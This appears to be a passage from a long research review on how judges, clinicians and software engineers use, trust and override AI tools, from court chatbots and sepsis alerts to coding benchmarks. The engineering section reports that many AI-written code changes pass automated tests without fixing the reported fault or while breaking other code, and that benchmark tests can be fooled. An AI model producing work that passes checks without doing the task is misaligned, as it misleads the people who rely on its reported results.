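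Opinions also varied with when the judges had access to the agents. Seven of the 19 had them throughout, six got them late and six lost them before the end. All seven with full access reported a positive experience, as did five of the six who started late, but only one of the six who lost access did. If access made no difference, that last group would have so few satisfied judges by chance only about 0.3% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence that access mattered, because the groups may have differed in other ways and the court compared them on many questions. Only two of the six who lost access noticed a gap in their work afterwards, which suggests that the agents were not indispensable to them. They may have resented losing the agents or had too little time to learn to use them, since only one thought the access had lasted long enough.

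### Error rates in legal research

Judges have good reason to be wary of AI for legal research. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a study, coauthored by Ho, in which leading legal research products hallucinated, or presented false information as fact, between 17% and 33% of the time. At those rates, a judge who asked ten questions would have a 2% to 16% chance of seeing no hallucinations. By contrast, the best model now scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a widely used benchmark of legal reasoning.

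Newer products still make serious mistakes. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked an AI tool from Westlaw, a large legal database, to compare several states' open meeting laws. For Pennsylvania, it analysed a law on funding municipal pensions instead, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes but did substantially better on at least seven of ten states. These are a few broad surveys by researchers who want courts to have access to general-purpose models, so they don't settle which product is best for ordinary research. But they suggest that a judge who distrusts AI research may have formed that opinion using a weaker tool.

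Even an answer with accurate citations can be hard to check. Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 search a docket of 88,800 public comments on a change in federal environmental rules and analyse the objections. In 18 minutes, it produced a memo with quotations and precise references, but it had looked at only the top ten results of each search. A judge who checked every reference would catch any invented quotations but would not find the objections that the model had missed.

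People also miss things. When Justice Stephen Breyer's chambers compiled a 43-page list of federal offices whose heads the president can't freely remove, they left out the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. An AI system from Stanford found that office, along with 93% of those on Breyer's list, in under an hour. So research tools can be useful even when their answers are incomplete, as long as judges don't treat the results as exhaustive.

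### Occasional and regular use in US federal courts

Of the 112 US federal judges who replied to the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 22.4% used AI at least weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. Only about a third of those who had used AI, then, used it at least weekly. Because the sample is small, random error alone means that the true share of judges who use AI at least weekly could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 30%.

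Some judges who used AI occasionally hardly thought of themselves as users. Fifteen who had reported using at least one of the listed tools went on to say, "I don't use AI in my work." More judges had tried Westlaw's AI research tools than any other listed tool (38.4%), but only 13.4% used them every week. For ChatGPT, 28.6% had tried it and 4.5% used it every week.

Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30.0% of judges, while only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Judges who used AI for research didn't necessarily trust its legal answers. One judge used it on broad questions to find relevant authorities, where checking adds little work because the judge would read those authorities anyway. Another judge described a law clerk's experiment in which AI cited 11 cases in a memo and ten were fake.

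Use also varied with the type of court, as did training.

| Type of judge (number of replies) | Use AI at least weekly | Never use it | Attended AI training from the court administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy (31) | 32.2% | 35.5% | 36.7% |
| Magistrate (32) | 21.9% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| District (43) | 13.9% | 46.5% | 16.7% |

District judges had the least training and used AI the least, but this is weak evidence that training increases use. Judges who already like AI may be more likely to attend training, and bankruptcy work may suit the tools better. Rules also affect use, since 20.4% of judges formally prohibit their staff from using AI and another 17.6% discourage it.

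### Long tests in Alaska and Los Angeles

In Alaska, court staff had doubts about a tool they were building. The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, is a chatbot that guides the public through probate, the legal process for transferring a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the project was planned for three months but took well over a year. AVA was supposed to answer only from approved material, but when staff asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although the state has no law school.

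Staff wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Running the test and marking the answers by hand took too long, so they cut the list to 16, or to 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. Checking the answers was the main expense, while the AI itself cost about 11 cents for 20 queries under one set-up.

A shorter test also provides less reassurance. A run of 16 correct answers to randomly chosen questions is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 17%, while a run of 91 lowers that limit to about 3%. Staff deliberately kept some questions that AVA had got wrong, so its short list wasn't random, but a few hard questions can't rule out rare errors elsewhere. Staff also expect to keep testing as the underlying models change. When Microsoft replaced GPT-4.0 with GPT-4.1, the court in Québec had to retest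 every agent and postpone the launch by several weeks.

The Alaska courts had hoped AVA would do what staff at their self-help centre do, but Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, said they were "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion". The courts released the tool in January 2026 with a more modest aim.

In February 2026, the Los Angeles Superior Court began piloting an AI clerk from the company Learned Hand, under a contract worth about $314,000. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reported in May that six judges and their research attorneys were using it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said the tests used motions that had already been decided and that the court was "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into use.

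The court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, including accurate research and sound analysis. Officials would not describe the criteria in detail, and Learned Hand had not published the results of its own tests for accuracy and bias. So there was no public evidence of how well the tool worked or whether it saved time.

Decided motions are useful for testing because evaluators can compare the AI's draft with a real ruling. But evaluators can't use them to learn how a draft affects a judge who hasn't yet made a decision. One Los Angeles judge, who objected to using AI to review claims that racial bias had tainted a conviction or sentence, feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The contract allows this use, though the court says it hasn't begun. A judge could reasonably refuse AI help with those claims and accept it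 for a routine dispute over lawyers' fees.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Many judges have worked for years with a simpler kind of algorithm, which predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or be arrested again. It recommends release or detention, and the judge decides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of defendants.

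Nobody can see what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the court's nearly random assignment of cases, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 70% with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of these people, so their outcomes are missing, but other judges released more defendants like them.

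Now suppose that judges who release 80% of this low-score group see 14% misconduct among those they release, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group, which is the algorithm's misconduct rate. The first judge's 18% is two percentage points higher. The comparison uses the same release rate for both because a lenient judge may see more misconduct just from releasing riskier people.

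The weakest step is extending the line to people whom even lenient judges detained. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the line in other ways, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated a range for everyone else. The method also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct at their chosen release rate. The law in this setting requires that, but a judge who considered a defendant's children anyway would seem less skilled than one who didn't.

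This is stronger evidence that experts wrongly overrule accurate advice than most laboratory studies provide, because the defendants and the consequences were real. Algorithm aversion doesn't fully explain the overruling, since the judges did respond to the recommendations. Their release rates fell sharply at the score where the advice switched from release to detention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. These results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a release that goes wrong is easier to defend if the algorithm advised it.

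The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues suggest that training judges to focus on the most relevant of these factors might improve their decisions.

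### Training in Pakistan

Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first got the assistant, JudgeGPT, and the specific training. The second got JudgeGPT and the general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. The specific training consisted of six 90-minute evening classes over three weeks and included practice in checking sources.

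| Compared with the group without JudgeGPT | JudgeGPT with specific training | JudgeGPT with general course |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 1,197 | 180 |
| Additional logins per judge | 56 | 10 |
| Additional prompts per judge | 212 | 25 |
| Support for using generative AI as a judge (scale of 1 to 4) | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Share who say they use generative AI frequently | +13 points | +5 points (may be chance) |

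Many judges with the specific training had JudgeGPT for longer, which may inflate their prompt totals. Comparing judges after 40 weeks of access is fairer, and those with the specific training had still sent roughly four times as many prompts, with more than 200 per judge against fewer than 50.

Specific training greatly increased judges' use of the assistant but made no difference to their support for AI, which rose equally in both groups that got the assistant. A court that relied on this opinion question would have concluded that the training was a waste of time. Support had little room to rise, since judges without JudgeGPT already averaged 3.5 out of 4.

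The training also moved judges' requests toward improving or summarising text and away from open legal questions, which the trainers had warned against. Judges can check a clearer version of a paragraph by reading it, because they already know what it should say. If they ask when a landlord may evict a tenant, they have to open the cited rulings, confirm they support the answer, and look for others that contradict it. Under the break-even rule, that checking can take up all the time saved.

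JudgeGPT makes part of this easier by linking its answers to passages in its sources. But it retrieves only ten passages per question from a library of 129,235 documents, so a judge can't assume it has found every relevant ruling.

Districts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. Pakistan's official statistics cover whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared the change in each district's total with the share of its judges who had been assigned to the first round of training, in March 2024. They estimated that training all of a district's judges, rather than none, would add 9,239 resolved cases a year. In the median district, where the share was about 20%, that works out to 1,848 more cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201.

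That is a surprisingly large effect. If the trained fifth of judges produced the whole increase, and had previously resolved an average number of cases, they must have resolved about 32% more cases each. Yet judges with the specific training logged in only about 1.5 times a week on average. Some may have saved a lot of time per visit, but the district figures could have other explanations. Participating judges were picked at random for the first round of training, but judges chose whether to participate. Districts with many keen judges therefore had more trained judges, and might have been speeding up anyway. The researchers found little sign of this in earlier years, but they have only one year of data after the training began.

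The 6.3% also can't be credited to training alone, because it comes from comparing districts with more and fewer judges who had both JudgeGPT and the specific training. The group with JudgeGPT and only the general course started in 2025, after the court statistics end, so nobody knows whether access alone would have had the same effect on cases.

Measured quality did not fall. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases changed by less than 1% at median exposure, though it will take years to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse. An AI grader rated judges' later opinions above their earlier ones in 59% of comparisons for judges with the specific training and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT, a difference that is only marginally significant. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the grader's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the estimates of how many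 statutes and precedents judges cited are too imprecise to rule out a large drop.

The evidence that training increases use is strong because researchers assigned the training at random. The evidence on task choice is weaker because no court randomly assigned judges to different tasks, and JudgeGPT's training changed both what judges used AI for and how much they used it. Still, Québec's judges mostly chose the kind of work that Pakistan's trainers recommended, which was rewriting text whose meaning they already knew. US federal judges, most of whom had attended no court training in AI, used it mainly for legal research, and few used it every week.

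## Clinics: are clinicians right when they override an accurate system?

Overrides are easier to check in medicine than in the courts, because clinicians often see whether the patient recovers or gets worse. How likely an override is to be right depends heavily on how often the system's alerts are right, and a hospital can't tell that from the system's headline score.

### Why an accurate system can give mostly false alarms

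A system's *sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Clinicians who receive the alerts mostly notice the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a warning system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For 1,000 patients, that gives:

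| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are right, or about one in seven. Patients without sepsis are so numerous that 10% of them far outnumber 80% of those with it. For a sensitivity of *s*, a specificity of *c* and a share *π* of patients with the condition, the positive predictive value is

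sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

On a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, two-thirds of the same system's alerts would be correct. In the first hospital, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time but would miss all 16 patients the system had found. So a high share of correct overrides doesn't prove that a clinician is judging alerts well.

Most systems produce a risk score, and the hospital picks the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates the scores across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the condition is, it is useful for comparing models,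 but a hospital can't use it to predict how many of its alerts will be false.

### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Sánchez describes an independent test, published in 2021, in which the model scored 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the standard alert threshold gave a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. At those rates, the model misses about two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight alerts are false.

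Results from later tests varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Two doctors at different hospitals could therefore have held opposite opinions of the product and both been right. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who had just ordered antibiotics for a suspected infection would learn little from a sepsis alert that the order helped to trigger.

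Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis.

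| Health system | AUROC | Patients who developed sepsis | Alerts that were right | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 3.2 hours |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients had sepsis. At every site the new version outperformed the old one, whose alerts were correct 7% to 14% of the time at the same sensitivity. The better model therefore reduced false alarms, though most alerts were still false.

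These percentages count each hospital visit once. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. If each took five minutes, 35 alerts would take almost three hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the number considerably but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

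The 60% sensitivity also somewhat overstates the model's performance. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before having a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there.

Wong and colleagues compared the timing of the alerts with when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a test for lactate, which rises in severe sepsis. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before any of these orders, so it could have given clinicians useful time. But the study did not record who read the alerts, who dismissed them or whether patients did better.

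An alert could also help create the evidence that it was right. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might have prompted those orders. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals introduced the new version, so the effect is probably small.

Whether clinicians are right to override these alerts depends on what they decline to do. At Michigan, a doctor who won't start treatment based only on an alert will usually be right, since seven in eight flagged patients don't have sepsis. Not checking the patient at all is harder to defend. Checking eight patients for five minutes each would take 40 minutes and find one person with a condition that can kill within days. A hospital that gets one alert per patient should want its staff to check. Ignoring many alerts is much more reasonable when only one in 35 is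 useful and staff already suspect sepsis in some of the flagged patients.

### Radiologists who stopped looking

*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) follows a commercial tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans at a large public hospital in Brisbane. The researchers held 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers, from a year before the hospital introduced the tool to a year after. They sorted the answers using a framework called NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), which separates problems with a technology from problems with its users, the organisation and the wider health system.

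Four radiologists tried the tool in 2021 and reported good experiences. Once the whole department had it, colleagues complained of false marks, including a circle around faeces in the bowel, and of extra images they didn't know what to do with. Trainees called the tool inaccurate during the rollout. A year later, some senior radiologists had stopped using it. One of them said, "It slows you down because you have to verify each little dot." Another radiologist wrote the report first, then looked at the AI's marks, but rarely changed anything. A third held back finished reports for hours in case the AI's results arrived late.

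Liability made it harder for radiologists to ignore the marks selectively. They felt obliged to review anything that appeared on the screen, and nobody had settled whether they or the vendor would be liable for the software's mistakes. Training might have helped, but some staff recalled only a meeting announcing the tool.

Naicker and colleagues counted the barriers and the helpful factors that people mentioned. The totals need adjusting for the number of interviews.

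| | Before | During rollout | A year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers mentioned | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Helpful factors per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The number of barriers per interview peaked during the rollout and then fell, while positive comments kept increasing. The total number of barriers was highest a year after the rollout only because there were twice as many interviews. This fits the idea that part of the rejection was temporary. But technical problems still made up half of the barriers a year later, so the staff needed more than time to get used to the tool.

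The interviews are much better evidence of why people gave up on the tool than of whether they were right to. The researchers didn't measure how many people stopped using it, how often its marks were correct, or what radiologists missed by ignoring them. Similar tools reach sensitivities and specificities above 80% in published tests. But if real abnormalities are rare, most of the marks can still be false, as in the sepsis example.

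A good score can also leave out the cases that a system rejects. Google's AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had matched specialists in the laboratory before Google tried it in 11 clinics in Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that it rejected 393 of the first 1,838 eye photographs, or 21%, for poor quality. Nurses then had to retake photographs or send patients to a specialist elsewhere, sometimes when the nurses themselves saw nothing wrong with the eye.

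### What a simulated case leaves out

Newer systems can work through a whole case instead of flagging a single problem. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

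An earlier paper on the same project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the hard cases work. The researchers built them from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must ask another AI model, which has the full case, for every further detail. This is an improvement on exam questions, which supply the relevant facts in advance.

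These test conditions are still far from those of a clinic. Every patient in the journal's cases has a serious illness, so a system that tends to suspect rare diseases has little chance to raise a false alarm. In a general practice, where many patients have coughs and sore backs, that tendency could lead to many needless tests. The emergency cases are a better guide on this point. In both sets, though, the answers are based on a written record, and nobody has to calm a frightened patient or decide whether a faint sound in the chest is a heart murmur. The physicians were also generalists working alone. In a hospital, they would have sent many of the hardest cases to a specialist.

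The physicians and the AI worked separately in this comparison, so no doctor had the chance to reject the AI's correct advice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients and reports that Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

Tests on real patients' records are somewhat less artificial. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one where the AI outperformed doctors at diagnosis, though it worked from text alone. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who wasn't involved, called the AI "possibly ready for prime time". He thought the open question was how to bring it into clinical work in a way that improves care.

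### One model, two kinds of rollout in Kenya

Clinical officers at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, began using an AI assistant called AI Consult in February 2024. At first they had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that the officers often ignored correct advice when they got it.

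Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background. It reviews the record whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert, but they can then proceed without changing anything. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly for its speed, because late advice is hard to act on. In early tests, the tool had checked the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it.

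In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the new version. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits, and had 108 physicians rate a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the AI. For the first month, clinicians with access had training but no further encouragement. They left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound.

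From March, Penda actively supported the rollout. Respected colleagues coached clinicians and explained cases in which an alert had helped. Managers told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the group without access.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI, first month (95% interval) | Reduction with AI, next seven weeks (95% interval) |
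|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

This is only limited evidence that deployment matters more than accuracy, even though the underlying model was the same in both periods. During the first month, Penda also discovered that the system had become slow and cut the average response time to under three seconds. It adjusted the alert thresholds, and clinicians gained practice. Penda didn't randomly assign the coaching, so nobody can separate its effect from those of the other changes.

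Chance may also have played a part. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that, if nothing had changed between the two periods, differences this large would occur about 4% of the time for history-taking, 7% for treatment and 18% for diagnosis. Another limitation is that the physicians rated written records. A clinician ranked on unresolved alerts has a reason to write notes that clear the AI's alerts, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

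The randomized trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* began days later, with an almost identical tool and no added incentives to use it. The trial's main result was no clear change in treatment failures, but clinicians with the AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. The AI cost about four cents per patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so a large loss of time doesn't explain why clinicians ignored the AI's advice.

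Better decisions may have had little effect on treatment failures because only 2% of patients had one without the AI. The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Showing a modest effect on rarer events, such as deaths and hospital stays, would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

Some benefits would also take longer than the trial's 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits the AI with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A child sent home with that defect might easily have seemed well two weeks later.

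Penda's experience is good evidence that managers can get clinicians to act on a model's advice more often without changing the model, and reasonable evidence that this reduces errors in the record. To learn whether active support also helps patients, Penda would have to randomly assign it to some of the clinics that have the AI, then follow patients for longer.

### How often clinicians wrongly rejected good advice

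The trial also provides the most direct evidence on overrides. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The 1,000 cases included 195 in which the clinician followed the advice fully. Even if the panel had objected to all 195, it would also have objected to 521 of the 805 cases in which the clinician rejected some or all of the advice. So **in the panel's view, at least 65% of these full or partial overrides were wrong.** With the sepsis alerts, by contrast, a clinician who declined to treat on the alert alone would have been right at least 74% of the time.

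The panel's verdict may be too harsh. A clinician might know that a patient can't afford a test, or that the pharmacy has run out of a drug, and not write it down. The panel also saw the AI's advice, which may have made other reasonable choices look worse.

Korom and colleagues' raters had no such advice to sway them. They found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green signal. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. Red alerts did mark the riskier decisions, but more than half of the diagnoses that stayed red were acceptable. These figures include clinicians who never saw the alerts, so they are better evidence of the alerts' accuracy than of why clinicians overrode them.

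Some clinicians at Penda rejected far more advice than others. By the end of the study, the most responsive tenth of clinicians left no red alerts unresolved. Among the least responsive tenth, the rate of unresolved red alerts rose again toward the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged. A more accurate model is unlikely to fix disengagement, which is a different problem from poor judgment about particular alerts.

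Other clinicians do judge advice case by case. The physicians in the dermatology experiment rejected bad advice more readily than good advice, but they still rejected a lot of good advice.

A hospital can find out how far to trust a system's alerts before clinicians see any of them. Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for its comparison group, recording the alerts without displaying them. Naicker and colleagues recommend the same for radiology, where early false marks had damaged trust that later improvements didn't fully restore. If a hospital checked a few months of hidden alerts against what happened to the patients, it would learn the alerts' positive predictive value on its own wards. Once clinicians can see the alerts, reviewers could check a random sample of dismissed ones and ask the clinicians what they knew that wasn't in the record.

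## Engineering: does work that passes the tests survive review, and does AI save time?

Researchers can compare benchmark scores with expert opinion more directly in software than in most fields, because an automatic grader and an expert can judge the same piece of work. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies have used widely since 2024, consists of 500 tasks from the history of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. For each task, a model reads a description of a real fault or missing feature and changes the code, and the grader runs tests on the result. In a real project, the change would also have to satisfy a *maintainer*, one of the people who look after the code and decide which changes to merge.

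### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

In a study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had originally merged. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason.

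The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. All of these had previously been merged, so some of the rejections must reflect differences between reviewers or changing standards. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. The figures below are rough averages over the five models, calculated from METR's published counts.

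| Outcome | Per 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the automatic grader | 56 |
| Maintainers would merge | 21 |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted for the human baseline | 31 |

METR estimates the gap between the grader and the adjusted figure at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

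That standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR didn't allow for uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 18 and 30 points, which is still large.

Maintainers refused some changes for poor quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the project, and some passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers found Claude Opus 4's changes barely more acceptable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures passed the tests and fell short only on quality. As a result, the benchmark score rose by much more than the number of changes a project could use.

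The models had only one attempt at each task, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. But METR did make it easier for the models to pass review by removing stray debugging files and asking maintainers to overlook missing tests.

Maintainers are unlikely to have rejected the models' changes only because they needed small corrections. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half of what the grader gave them. About 85% of the human changes were rated at 80% or higher. Distrust of AI is also an unlikely explanation, because the maintainers didn't know which changes came from a model.

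### Faults in the tests themselves

Benchmark tests sometimes reject working solutions. In February, OpenAI (2026) published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had tests that failed working solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task properly might score only about 84%. The top score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also warned of growing contamination from models training on the published solutions, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

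It later withdrew that recommendation. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of these tasks broken, while a review by software engineers, five per task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

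These faults can push a score in either direction. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so good work fails. Others barely check the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80% of them all must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes may include good solutions that happened to satisfy a strict test as well as incomplete solutions that a weak test accepted.

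The audits also raise a question about METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the grader. METR checked 31 failed changes from 27 tasks and found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one task. OpenAI's much higher figure is compatible with this because the two measured different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could fail a working solution, among tasks chosen because a model kept failing them. METR asked whether particular failed changes deserved merging, and a change that works can still be too badly written to merge. Correcting for the grader's mistakes made little difference to METR's results, so faulty tests don't explain why maintainers refuse so much of the code that passes.

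### Developers who were slower and thought they were faster

A developer can get AI-assisted work accepted and still lose time on it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which measured this with 16 developers on 246 real tasks that took two hours on average. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

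The developers forecast the effect of AI before the work and estimated it again afterwards. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the answers are equivalent to:

| Source | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
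| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the work | 80 |
| Measured result (95% interval) | 119 (102 to 139) |

The slowdown in the raw averages was larger, at 34%. The tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers had made before the random assignment, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

These developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of the AI, and using it for months barely changed their minds.

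**Experts' approval of a tool can therefore be as mistaken as their rejection of it.** These 16 people would have told a company considering the tools that they saved a fifth of their time by using them. Radiologists and dermatologists made the opposite mistake, so a buyer can't apply the same correction to every expert's opinion.

Developers may also approve of AI for reasons other than speed. Some said working with it took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. They could reasonably prefer an easier two hours to a harder hour and forty minutes, but these developers also believed they were saving time.

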